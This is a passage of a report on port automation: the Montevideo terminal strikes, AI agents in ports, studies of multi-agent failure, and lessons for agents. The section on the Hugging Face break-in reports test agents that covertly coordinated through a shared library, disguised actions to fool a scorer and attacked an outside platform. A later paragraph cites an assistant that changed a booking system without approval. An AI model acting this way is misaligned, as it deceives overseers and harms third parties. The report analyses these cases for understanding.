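During 2026 the dispute shifted from the program to the number of paid days. In January Supra called a national port strike to win 13 guaranteed days a month, and work stopped at TCP and other operators (Prensa Latina's *Port strike continues in Uruguay*, 2026). Reinaldo said some port workers were hired and dismissed on the same day (El Cronista's *Paro de dos días en el puerto de Montevideo*). By June the issues at TCP were guaranteed shifts, pay and the effects of automation (Kuehne+Nagel's *Labour dispute disrupts operations at Uruguay's Montevideo container terminal*).

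TCP said in Worldports' *Uruguay* that in August the union again asked for a shorter day without loss of pay, which construction workers had recently won. The company offered to guarantee 22 days a month, but the union wanted 24 (Abelenda, 2026, *Sindicato de TCP considera que hubo “avances” para solucionar conflicto*). On 7 September the union began an indefinite strike, and lorries waited up to 18 hours, according to India Seatrade News' *Montevideo Container Terminal Hit by Indefinite Strike* (2026).

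The government then ordered minimum services at the port for the first time. Supra called the order excessive and a limit on the right to strike, according to la diaria's *El Supra resolvió un paro nacional portuario para el lunes* (2026), and kept calling one-day strikes. The sides reached an agreement in principle on 30 September and signed it a week later. The five-year agreement includes a peace clause (Telenoche, 2026). The next day the government lifted the order, according to La República's *Gobierno levanta resolución de esencialidad en Terminal Cuenca del Plata* (2026).

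The agreement guarantees 17 to 22 days' pay a month, depending on the worker's band (la diaria's *Terminal Cuenca del Plata y el sindicato portuario firmaron convenio* (2026)). The company had already offered 22 days in August, before the long strike, though workers also won other improvements. The reported gains concern paid days and do not include the six-hour day, which the union had made its condition for accepting Navis.

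### Strike days and lost traffic

Gonzalo Hontou, TCP's commercial manager, told Ward that strikes had affected 60 days between January and 10 July 2026. Some were general strikes that other unions also joined, so they had nothing to do with the terminal. Uruguay's exporters counted 33 affected days at the port in 2026 up to 18 August, compared with 35 in all of 2025 (Telenoche (2026)). They had as much reason as TCP to emphasize the damage, so their lower figure suggests that TCP included days with only a short stoppage. A list of the hours lost each day would show whether it did.

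Strikes drove some ships away. In early July, two regular ocean services skipped TCP and two others left early, and in August MSC withdrew a service because of "labour disputes".

But the port lost most of its traffic before TCP started up Navis. Montevideo handled 1.12 million TEU in 2024 and 857,491 in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it handled 439,464 TEU, about the same as in the first half of 2025. At that pace, a full year comes to about 880,000 TEU, so roughly nine-tenths of the drop from 2024 to 2025 had appeared before the startup.

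Much of the missing cargo was Paraguayan trade that had switched to Buenos Aires. Hontou calls this shift cyclical and expects the trade to return. Earlier strikes in Montevideo, in September 2025, may still have contributed to the decline.

More surprisingly, traffic held level in early 2026 despite so many strikes. A terminal that has lost a large share of its cargo has spare capacity, so it can catch up faster after each stoppage. The figures for the second half of 2026 will be a better test because they will include the September strike and MSC's withdrawal.

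### Rotterdam in 2016 and Australia in 2026

Rotterdam settled a dispute over automation with much less disruption. Two fully automated terminals opened on new land there in 2015, and the Dutch union FNV feared that the older terminals would lose hundreds of jobs. Dockworkers struck for 24 hours in January 2016, the port's first strike in more than a decade. That summer the container terminals promised no forced redundancies until mid-2020 and let older workers work fewer hours while keeping most of their pay. The deal did not restrict automation, which suited a port where the new terminals were already running.

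Australian dockworkers are bargaining from a weaker legal position. DP World plans to introduce automated trucks at its four container terminals in Australia. The Maritime Union of Australia says this could threaten up to a thousand jobs, about 60 percent of the dockworkers, according to The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront*. The union also says DP World is testing AI software to draw up work schedules, which office staff do now. The union wants a 28-hour week without loss of pay for members whose jobs are at risk.

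The union cannot legally strike until its contract expires in 2028, so in 2026 it turned to advertising and asked the government to change the law to let workers bargain over how employers introduce technology. CICTAR, a pro-union tax group, argues in a report prepared for the campaign that dockworkers' share of DP World's Australian revenue has fallen from about half to a third since 2019, while charges on landside customers have risen.

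A falling wage share does not show that automation is to blame, especially as the trucks have not arrived yet. If revenue grew because of higher charges, the share would fall even if every worker kept the same job and pay. CICTAR's better point is that if terminals come to need fewer workers but charge the same, the operator will keep the difference unless somebody bargains for part of it.

The demand for shorter hours is similar to Supra's in Montevideo. Both unions proposed that workers benefit from the technology by working fewer hours, which spreads the remaining work over more people. Some employers have settled without such a dispute. The highly automated Victoria International Container Terminal in Melbourne has signed a union agreement that runs until 2029, according to FreshPlaza's *Victoria International Container Terminal signs union deal until 2029*.

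### How a few workers can stop a port

A container passes through a series of steps, and if even a very small group of workers stops doing its step, the others soon have nothing to do. In October 2025, Rotterdam's lashers, who fasten and unfasten the containers on deck, walked out over pay. Ships could not be unloaded at Europe's largest port, whose terminals include some of the most automated in the world. A court ordered the lashers back to work after five days, and they then won raises of 17 to 20 percent over three years (The Maritime Executive's *Shipping Backlog Eases with Tentative Settlement in Rotterdam Strike*). In Montreal, a strike by a terminal operator's office workers halted a significant part of the port from September 2025 (World Port Development's *Striking office workers reach agreement with Montreal terminal operator*, 2026).

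Tight coupling makes short strikes especially effective. By the formula in the previous section, a terminal that normally uses 80 percent of its capacity needs four days to clear the backlog from one lost day, and at 90 percent it needs nine, while the strikers lose only one day's pay. If they strike again before the terminal has caught up, the delays accumulate. Ships on a fixed schedule will not wait, so the terminal can lose a whole call to a stoppage of a few hours.

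Most of the cost falls on people outside the negotiations. In September 2026 the ministry in Montevideo was trying to settle the size of a special payment. The union wanted 50,000 pesos per worker, and the lower proposal was 27,500 (Subrayado (2026)). For all 550 employees, the difference would have been about 12.4 million pesos, or roughly US$300,000. Hauliers estimated their own losses at US$1 million a day and called themselves hostages (Telenoche (2026)). Their estimate may be high, and the payment was only one of the items in dispute. But even if the losses were much lower, outsiders would have lost more in two or three days than the amount separating the two sides on the payment. Some of the damage was permanent. El Cronista's *Federación Rural reclama que se levante conflicto en el puerto de Montevideo* reported that, in one stoppage, meat plants had to take back containers of fresh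 beef and find other uses for it.

Those losses put pressure on the government, which in turn puts pressure on both sides. This can help the union, as when ministers in Uruguay drafted a compromise, but it can also restrict the strike. Courts and governments intervened at Rotterdam and Montevideo once the wider damage was large enough. In Rotterdam, the logistics companies had asked the court to ban or limit the strike because of its effect on society, according to FreshFruitPortal's *Port of Rotterdam strike comes to an end*.

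Automation may increase the bargaining power of the workers who remain, though the drivers it replaces lose theirs. The economist Alfred Marshall argued in the 1890s that a group can win large raises if employers cannot do without its work and its wages are a small part of the total cost. When machines replace most drivers, the wage bill shrinks, and lashers or the few people who know how to restart the system may meet these conditions better than the drivers did.

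A rival terminal weakens the union's power, because ships can go there. Shipping lines moved to Buenos Aires, and dockworkers have to weigh any raise against the work that may not come back. In October 2026 Uruguay's economy minister said the government was studying whether the law allowed Montecon's proposal for a new container terminal. A second terminal would give ships an alternative within the port, unless the union went on strike at both. It would also reduce TCP's power over its customers.

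### Fewer strikes or more

The recent record gives little support to the claim, sometimes made by operators, that automation protects terminals against strikes because fewer workers can walk out. Lashers stopped ships in Rotterdam, where driverless vehicles and cranes had operated since 1993. In Hamburg, HHLA had strikes over pay in 2026, although its Altenwerder terminal has been automated since it opened. A fully automated terminal still needs lashers, mechanics, control-room staff and, at most sites, crane operators. It also depends on pilots and tug crews, whom it does not employ.

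Automation might still shorten strikes or make them rarer. A terminal with automated yard cranes might keep serving lorries while the quay stood idle, and a smaller workforce might be easier to keep satisfied. Comparing the number of strike days at terminals before and after automation would help to test this, but nobody seems to have published the figures.

Navis probably started the Montevideo dispute in 2025 but probably wasn't the reason it lasted a year. The dockworkers stopped work within days of TCP starting up the system, which fits the argument unions often make that automation provokes strikes. But according to The Rio Times, the same terminal had a 72-hour strike in October 2021, four years before the new system, and the national strike of January 2026 was about guaranteed days in the whole port. The expired agreement mattered as much as Navis, because it left the workers free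 to strike and gave them a strong reason to use the new system as leverage for other demands.

On the East Coast, too, pay and automation are hard to separate. The workers went back after three days with a wage deal but no agreement on automation. The union would probably not have ended the strike then if it had cared only about automation. Still, the issue had interrupted the talks more than once, and it nearly caused a second strike in January 2025.

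On this evidence, a strike is most likely when an operator introduces new technology without an agreement on jobs and hours, and less likely once there is one. The evidence does not support the broader claims that either side makes. Rotterdam's promise on redundancies lasted four years. The East Coast contract runs until September 2030, and the one in Montevideo until the autumn of 2031. All three were negotiated, and automation has not made dockworkers less able to strike when such agreements expire.

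## AI agents in ports and other linked systems

AI agents could handle some of the exceptions that terminal software now leaves to people. Ports and their suppliers have announced many such agents since 2025, but few are running. The terminal agent with the most detailed published tests has worked only on a small test network.

### Agents in use, in development and in sales material

Port publicity uses the word "agent" loosely. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Embedding AI in Port and Terminal Operations* distinguishes AI that forecasts, AI that writes documents, AI that acts on its owner's behalf and AI that controls machines. Only AI that acts on its owner's behalf is an agent in the usual sense, and it raises the question of who has authority over its decisions.

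The clearest example already in operation is Qingdao Port's Berth Planning Agent, which Zhao (2026), in *Qingdao Port pushes intelligence deployment*, reports went into operation in November 2025. Planners used to combine 132 variables by hand and revise the plan several times a day, because one late ship could disrupt the whole schedule. The agent reads ship schedules, tides and other constraints, produces a plan within seconds and sends instructions directly to port equipment and terminal systems. The article's example is a ship carrying iron ore, not containers.

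The port puts the system's "berthing accuracy" at around 80 percent but does not define the term. If it means that four ships in five berth as planned, the fifth may simply have arrived late, and the figure would need to be compared with human planners' results. The operator made these claims in a state newspaper. The article doesn't say whether the agent uses a language model, and an ordinary optimisation program can also plan berths in seconds. The article also uses "agents" for image recognition software that checks video of conveyor belts for foreign objects.

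Most of the AI that ports use gives people better information and leaves the decisions to them. *Smarter ports* (Hassan, 2026) describes a system at Rotterdam that predicts a ship's arrival to within about 20 minutes, up to seven days ahead. Another at Los Angeles shows more than 5,000 companies what cargo is coming, up to 40 days in advance. In Shanghai, AI has cut the average time to find equipment faults by 20 percent, according to the terminal operator.

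*AI commercial returns questioned* (Bylett, 2026) reports a survey of 103 industry experts by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and TIC 4.0. In 44 percent of companies, AI applications had reached the scaling stage or beyond. The most popular use was extracting information from shipping documents, with 62 percent using or exploring AI for this purpose. The obstacles named were uncertain returns (41 percent), data quality (32 percent) and the difficulty of connecting systems (30 percent). The survey covered AI in general, so the share of companies that let an agent act by itself is presumably much smaller.

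*Cisco and PSA advance smart port resilience* (Strong, 2026) reports that the network company Cisco and the terminal operator PSA are developing AI to monitor systems at Singapore's Tuas port and prevent outages. If the AI works, it could help with failures like the one at Felixstowe, where managers misjudged the fault for weeks.

Sales material makes much bigger claims. In Port Technology's interview *RBS on super intelligent AI and the future of port automation*, the software supplier RBS promotes a "Superintelligent Agent" for terminals. Port Technology's *Huawei and Shandong Port Group Launch Global Smart Port Showcase* reports that a scheduling product cuts planning time from hours to minutes. Faster planning is useful only if staff seldom have to correct the plans, and the planning time doesn't show how often they do.

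Some suppliers are more cautious. Subbu Bhat of Tideworks, a competitor of RBS, said in Container Management's *Assist, recommend, automate* that "making decisions [with AI] is a little far away". In Noah News' *Tideworks advocates staged approach to AI adoption in container terminals*, he said that practical use was still mostly limited to assistance and recommendations. Tideworks sells the preparatory work it recommends, but Bhat's caution matches the survey. In Port Technology's (2026) summary, Marco Fehmer of the firm DSP similarly warns that an existing terminal has to connect its planning software, machine controls and outside partners before AI can help much.

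### PortAgent: adapting dispatch software to a new terminal

*PortAgent* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that adapts vehicle dispatching to a new terminal. Most of the team work at Chinese universities, and one works for the terminal operator COSCO Shipping Ports. Dispatching software seldom works at a second terminal without changes, because road layouts, fleets and local rules differ. Without the agent, staff describe what they need, an optimisation specialist rewrites the mathematical model, and a programmer implements and tests it, which can take weeks or months.

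PortAgent replaces the specialist and the programmer. The user supplies a map of the terminal's roads, a list of vehicles and jobs, and the local rules in ordinary language. A single language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then plays four roles in turn:

1. The *Knowledge Retriever* searches a library of standard formulas and specialist-written programs for the most relevant ones.
2. The *Modeler* writes out, in words, how to express this terminal and its rules as an optimisation problem.
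3. The *Coder* turns that description into a program, which hands the problem to a commercial solver.
4. The *Debugger* checks the program's structure and runs it in an isolated environment. If the program fails, the Debugger diagnoses the error and sends instructions back to the Modeler and Coder. The cycle can run up to three times.

Hu and colleagues tested the agent on a network of 20 points and 30 vehicles, each with a job already assigned. The program had to find routes that minimised

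*Z* = Σ *d*(*i*, *j*) · *x*(*v*, *i*, *j*),

where *d*(*i*, *j*) is the length of the road from point *i* to point *j*, and *x*(*v*, *i*, *j*) is 1 if vehicle *v* uses that road and 0 if not. The sum runs over all vehicles and roads. Each vehicle had to leave its starting point, reach its destination and leave every point in between as often as it entered.

Each test added one local rule. A road was closed, a vehicle was too tall for a bridge, or a vehicle with dangerous goods had to follow a set route. Hu and colleagues made five versions of each case with different starting points and destinations, then worded each version as a technician, an engineer and a scientist might, which gave 45 tests. A human expert solved each one separately to provide the right answer.

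All 45 programs ran, and 42 (93 percent) gave the right answer. The average time was 83 seconds. Removing the library cut the success rate to 27 percent, and removing the Debugger's correction cycle cut it to 33 percent, so the language model was not reliable without both. One worked example in the instructions gave better results than three, and a basic example worked better than one tailored to the case.

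The three failures are the most important result for a working terminal. In each, the program ran without crashing but encoded the rule incorrectly. One kept the vehicle carrying dangerous goods on the set route for its entire trip, when the route should have been only part of the trip. The Debugger catches programs that crash, so it did not detect these errors. Hu and colleagues found them because they had the expert's answers, which a terminal that used PortAgent to avoid hiring an expert would not have. At this rate, a terminal that made 15 such changes a day would get about one wrong plan a day, with no warning.

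Hu and colleagues also claim that the user's expertise makes no difference. The agent solved 13 of 15 cases worded by a "technician", 14 by an "engineer" and all 15 by a "scientist". The difference is not statistically significant, but a test with 15 cases per group would usually miss a real difference of this size. One would expect this pattern if vague wording causes misreadings.

The tests were also easier than dispatching in a real terminal. The published formula has no term that connects one vehicle with another, so each of the 30 routes is a separate shortest-path problem. Real vehicles block one another at the cranes, and that waiting accounts for much of the time a terminal loses. PortAgent has not run at a live terminal, and its 83 seconds is compared with a typical figure of "several hours to several days" for specialists, but nobody timed the specialists. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a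 small, fast model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably misread fewer rules. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can do a useful part of the custom programming that makes automation projects expensive, if somebody checks the result.

### Freight companies and their partners

Among the sectors close to ports, freight is where AI most often has to work across companies. According to Bylett, the Chinese government credits an AI logistics platform at Ningbo-Zhoushan with cutting customers' cargo preparation time by 50 percent, order processing time by 66 percent and average transport costs by 6.7 percent. The reported cost savings are much smaller than the time savings, which makes sense if most of the cost comes from lorries, ships and fuel. It is unclear whether the platform arranges transport by itself or gives staff options to choose from.

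BCG (2026) surveyed more than 180 logistics providers and shippers in January 2026. About 40 percent of the providers had moved beyond pilots, and about one in ten had scaled AI across their core operations. *How Southeast Asia Logistics Gain from Aggregating AI Opportunities*, another BCG publication, by Chin, Distler and colleagues, reports that only 13 percent of providers and 7 percent of shippers saw a measurable impact from their investments. It attributes this to tools that improve one company's work but whose output loses precision when it enters a partner's manual process.

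For example, an agent could calculate the best minute for a lorry to reach a terminal, but the saving disappears if a clerk retypes the booking into a system with two-hour slots. The terminal's own system would have to accept the exact time, and the terminal would have to keep to it. BCG sells advice on such projects, so it has some interest in describing the problem as one that companies can fix by spending more on connections. Still, for thirty years terminals have had the same trouble joining systems that work well separately.

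### How teams of agents fail

When a job is too large for one agent, designers often split it among several. Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied how this goes wrong in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, where LLM stands for large language model. In the first version, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), expert annotators went through the work of five open-source systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. The later version covers more than 1,600 records from seven systems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises its three groups of failures:

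- **Design.** The instructions are ambiguous, an agent's role is unclear, or a constraint is missing.
- **Misalignment between agents.** Communication breaks down, agents pursue conflicting objectives, or their records of the situation diverge.
- **Verification.** Nobody checks the output properly before the system finishes.

All three have counterparts in ports. At Auckland somebody weakened the acceptance tests, and at Felixstowe the yard record probably stopped matching the yard.

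Annotators using the 14 categories had an agreement score of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The categories are therefore fairly clear, but they do not predict which failures a particular design will have. Cemri and colleagues tried clearer roles and better coordination and found that these were not enough on their own. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their view that better base models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy". That forecast was based on models from early 2025 or before and needs testing again on current ones.

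*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026) classifies communication failures between agents and proposes using the categories to detect problems early. A case can have several labels because a single failure often has several interacting causes. The study does not cover the full range of real settings, and language models did part of the classification.

### When several agents do worse than one

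Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured whether a team of agents does better than a single one. The researchers, from Google and MIT, gave both the same tools and instructions and matched the total number of reasoning steps. They compared four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without checking them.
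- In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks it.
- In a decentralised team, every agent exchanges messages with every other.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets agents exchange messages.

The study covered nine models and six sets of tasks, which gave 260 combinations after excluding one model that Anthropic withdrew partway through. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team.

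| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
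| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

On average, teams of agents performed about the same as single agents (−0.3 percent). They helped a great deal in financial analysis, where one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings. They did badly in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and spent much of its effort on messages between agents.

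Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. There are exceptions, such as office tasks, where decentralised teams improved on a single agent's 63 percent success rate. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, because the command-line and software tests used only 20 tasks each.

Planning a ship's unloading looks more like the Minecraft task, since the order of moves matters and one late container holds up the next. Reading shipping documents is easy to divide among agents. If the pattern carries over to ports, teams of agents would help more with the documents than with the unloading, though Kim and colleagues did not test port work.

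In the study, independent agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times, and a coordinator reduced this to 4.4. These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, not the number of failed tasks. On average, a single agent failed 53 percent of the time and independent agents 63 percent, an increase by a factor of about 1.2. A seventeenfold rise from 53 percent would be impossible. The amplification figure also had no significant relationship with performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures of coordination.

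The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, and no team had more than about four agents. Better models could change the results in either direction. If a single agent succeeds more often, a team has less to add, and *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites 2026 work in which single agents often matched or beat teams at much lower cost. But better models may also coordinate better, which would help teams.

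### Agents that belong to different organisations

In these experiments, one designer built every agent, all the agents had the same goal, and the designer could always go back to a single agent. A port could not do this because the terminal, the shipping line and the haulier are separate companies, and each would have its own agent.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three types of risk. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to act together. In conflict, their goals differ and they harm one another's interests. In collusion, agents cooperate in a way that people do not want. All three could occur in ports. A terminal's agent and a haulier's agent might both want a quick collection but work from different release times. Hauliers' agents might reserve more gate slots than they need to keep others from using them. Pricing agents at rival terminals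 might learn to keep charges high without any human agreement. These examples are invented, and no port has reported such a case.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) draws a related distinction between agents that fail because they are unreliable and agents that competently pursue their own goals. Interaction between agents can make a familiar fault more or less common, and can also produce faults that no agent would show by itself. Testing each company's agent separately would therefore miss some of the risk. The largest known case so far involved agents from one company that were supposed to have no contact with one another.

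### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The test measured the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI meant to isolate from one another. Hugging Face had no part in running the test.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety organisation. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way. Some agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another through a software library they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through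 it over six days.

According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that started the message board passed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget. The successor became the main coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others. The agents' main aim was to fool the program that scored the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face mostly to learn how that program worked.

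More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they recognised that this was outside the task and unethical, but also said they wanted to help their peers. In about 7 percent of the records the investigators examined, agents had disguised some of their actions, in small trials meant to deceive the scorer.

At most about 6 percent of the agents that OpenAI launched used the board, assuming that "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Most of the others may never have found it, so their absence is not evidence that they would have refused. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The prototype accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its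 safeguards against hacking turned off for the test. The setting was therefore far from a normal deployment, and the impossible tasks strongly pushed agents towards cheating.

The investigation also had limits. It took six days, OpenAI defined the period it covered, and it excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions the investigators had already published, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential information, although the investigators stated that they had disclosed any other important removals. METR took no payment.

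In Hammond's terms, this was collusion. It also resembles Maersk's 2017 outage in that a shared service connected parts that people believed were separate, and an outside organisation suffered the consequences. The malware at Maersk spread by copying itself, whereas these agents found the connection, recruited others and chose a target that nobody had given them.

### Work that agents sustained for days

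The same agents were very capable. Some ran for days, built shared tools and kept a common project going as other agents ran out of budget. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long time. The agents duplicated some effort and had some conflicts, but they coordinated on a far larger scale than the four-agent teams of 2025. Kim and colleagues' doubtful results for teams may therefore be a poor guide to the newest models.

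The investigators themselves used agents for a long task. They had about 1,300 records of agents' activity, which they could not have read in six days. Most were very long, and many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed groups of other agents, analyze the records, and spent about $400,000 of computing credits provided by OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues say the agents made the investigation dramatically faster, and that one of this size would otherwise have been infeasible in the time.

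Checking the agents' analysis was the hard part. The agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they often accepted the reasoning in a record uncritically. Their reports were long and often failed to highlight the main findings. Wijk and colleagues spot-checked what they could, deferred to the agents on much of the rest, and expected some errors to remain. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

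## Which lessons from ports carry over to AI agents

AI agents have only a short record in ports, so older failures are the best available evidence of what could go wrong with them. The table covers the cases in which automated machines, or the software behind them, had problems. It leaves out the automated terminals in Los Angeles, Long Beach, Qingdao and Shanghai, which went into regular operation, so it can't be used to estimate how often automation fails.

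| Case | What was automated | What was shared | What failed first | How far it spread | Fallback | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auckland, 2016–22 | Straddle carriers in part of the yard | One yard, split between machines and drivers | Yard capacity, then control software | Tauranga, Northport, Lyttelton | The manual yard, short of staff | The port, its council owner, importers |
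| Maersk, 2017 | Bookings and terminal records | A company-wide network | Security, through accounting software | 17 terminals | Work by hand, extra storage | Maersk; customers with stranded cargo |
| Felixstowe, 2018 | Yard planning | One operating system | Messages to yard drivers | Other British and continental ports | A desk that corrected single records | Hauliers, importers, shipping lines, the port |
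| Nagoya, 2023 | Planning and gates | One operating system for five terminals | Security of the shared system | 37 ships, about 20,000 containers | Paper lists for ships, none for lorries | Hauliers and cargo owners |
| Hamburg, 2026 | Yard cranes, then vehicles | One yard, two transport systems | Productivity during conversion | Mostly HHLA's own terminals | Berths that still had drivers | HHLA and its owners |
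| North Carolina, 2026 | Records and gates | One authority's IT system | Security of that system | Three sites, for under a week | Gates and cargo by hand | Lorry drivers, through delays |
| Transnet, 2026 | Planning | Navis, across five terminals | Security of Navis | Five terminals | Priority for refrigerated cargo | Transnet and cargo owners |
| Montevideo, 2025–26 | Planning | One dominant terminal | Talks on software and hours | Ships went to Buenos Aires | A smaller operator nearby | Hauliers, exporters, strikers, the terminal |

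Driverless machines caused trouble in only two of the eight cases, Auckland and Hamburg. In the others, the trouble began in planning software, a network or a negotiation. In most of the eight cases, people who had no say over the software bore part of the cost. Hamburg is the main exception, because HHLA bore most of the known cost itself.

The cases differ most in how long the trouble lasted. After the attacks at Nagoya and Maersk, engineers knew they had to restore the system that had worked the day before. Felixstowe and Auckland had no working version to return to, because the new system had never worked properly on either site. The problems caused by an agent that makes bad decisions would probably be more like Felixstowe's, because the agent would keep running and staff would have to decide whether to trust it.

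### Five lessons tested on agents

Automated terminals tend to move fewer containers in service than in simulation, and AI agents may well also perform worse in service than in tests. The dispatching agent PortAgent did well on a small test network, but nobody has run it at a live terminal. Few of the logistics providers in BCG's survey had seen a measurable impact from AI of any kind.

The gap is probably smaller where one company controls the whole process. McKinsey estimated that early automators gained 20 to 40 percent in mining and 10 to 30 percent in warehousing, while ports fell short of expectations. A mine's owner controls nearly everything on its site, but a terminal's operator does not. The gap may also close faster for agents. Qingdao needed years to reach its record crane rates, whereas a company can replace the model behind an agent and rerun its tests within days.

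Exceptions limit the speed of many terminals because each one waits for a person. AI agents can resolve some exceptions themselves, so the slow step becomes checking work that looks finished. PortAgent's own checks missed its three wrong programs, and checking was also the hard part for the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. Terminals also had problems when they automated cumbersome procedures without simplifying them, and a company could easily repeat this mistake with agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to consider dropping low-value processes altogether, since that may be less risky than giving them to an agent.

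Like automated terminals, AI agents run into problems with older systems, but they need less engineering to connect to them. An agent can read emails and fill in web forms as a clerk does, so a haulier and a terminal need not rebuild their software to exchange a booking. They still need to agree on what the terms in a booking mean. If one side uses "ready" for a container that has left the ship and the other for one that customs has cleared, an agent will pass the misunderstanding on faster than a clerk would.

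Running both systems at once can also waste capacity, as it did in Auckland's divided yard. Suppose a gate has 40 slots an hour and reserves 20 for bookings through agents and 20 for phone bookings. If 30 lorries try to book through agents and 10 by phone, ten lorries go without a slot while ten phone slots stay empty.

The best-supported lesson is that shared software spreads faults. Malware disrupted Maersk's terminals through a shared network, and in July 2026 a shared software library connected agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Agents need more careful separation than terminals because they may find connections that nobody had recognised. After the OpenAI incident, the US national standards institute (NIST) and two other agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) for organisations that train or test very capable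 agents. It recommends giving each agent infrastructure that is used only once and restricting agents to their intended channels.

The port record does not fully support the claim that excluded workers resist, because new technology was only one cause of the strikes in Montevideo and seems to have played no part in Hamburg's. There is even less evidence about how workers respond to agents, although the Australian dockworkers' union is already campaigning against AI that draws up work schedules. Agents mostly take over office work, and office workers can also stop a port, as the strike in Montreal showed. Excluding workers can also leave a project short of practical knowledge. Auckland's project team had too few experienced people to tell it how the terminal really ran, and an agent's designers can make the same mistake.

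### Where the comparison breaks down

Fixed automation stops when its rules don't cover a situation. If the number on a container does not match the record, for example, the program waits while somebody rings the shipping line. An agent could compare the booking, the gate photograph and the ship's list, and work out that two digits had been swapped. This would remove many of the delays that have slowed automated terminals for thirty years. But staff notice a problem when a program stops, and they may not notice one if an agent guesses wrongly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, which is sensible but loses some of the time saved.

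Agents are also cheaper to change and withdraw. Giving up was expensive for Auckland and would be for HHLA, whereas a company can switch an agent off in minutes or go back to an earlier version. This is probably the most important difference in the agents' favour, because it makes small trials affordable. It has limits, though. The supplier can change the model too, and tests of the old version then lose much of their value. Switching an agent off is also cheap only as long as somebody can still do its work. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with agencies from six other countries, warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. (Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as a crane's controllers.)

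Withdrawing an AI agent does not undo what it has done. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not reverse this.

Agents behave less predictably than the software that runs cranes. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent given the same instructions twice may act differently, because of randomness in the model or small changes in its surroundings. One successful test of a case therefore proves little. If each trial has the same independent chance of an error, a company needs about 150 error-free trials to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 2 percent, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it is below one in a thousand.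 The directorate also says that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, and no number of trials corrects for that.

Many companies' agents may also run on the same underlying model, which has no exact counterpart in ports. The program that failed at Felixstowe worked at other ports, whereas a weakness in an AI model could appear at every company that uses it, even if each runs its agent on its own servers. Separate systems like those that protected Durban Gateway would then offer less protection. Buying models from different suppliers helps only partly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong in one large set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

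Finally, a terminal's machines all work for the terminal, whereas agents from several companies would have owners with different interests. The gym assistant got its user the classes but left another customer worse off. A haulier's agent with access to a gate's booking system could do the same to a rival haulier, even if its software worked correctly and nobody told it to cheat.

McKinsey estimated that full coordination among everyone who uses a port might be worth more than $1.5 billion a year at a port handling six to eight million TEU. Terminal operators might directly capture less than 20 percent of that, although they usually pay for most of the investment. Unless other port users contribute, a terminal has good reason to build an agent that serves the terminal first.

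### Errors across five handovers

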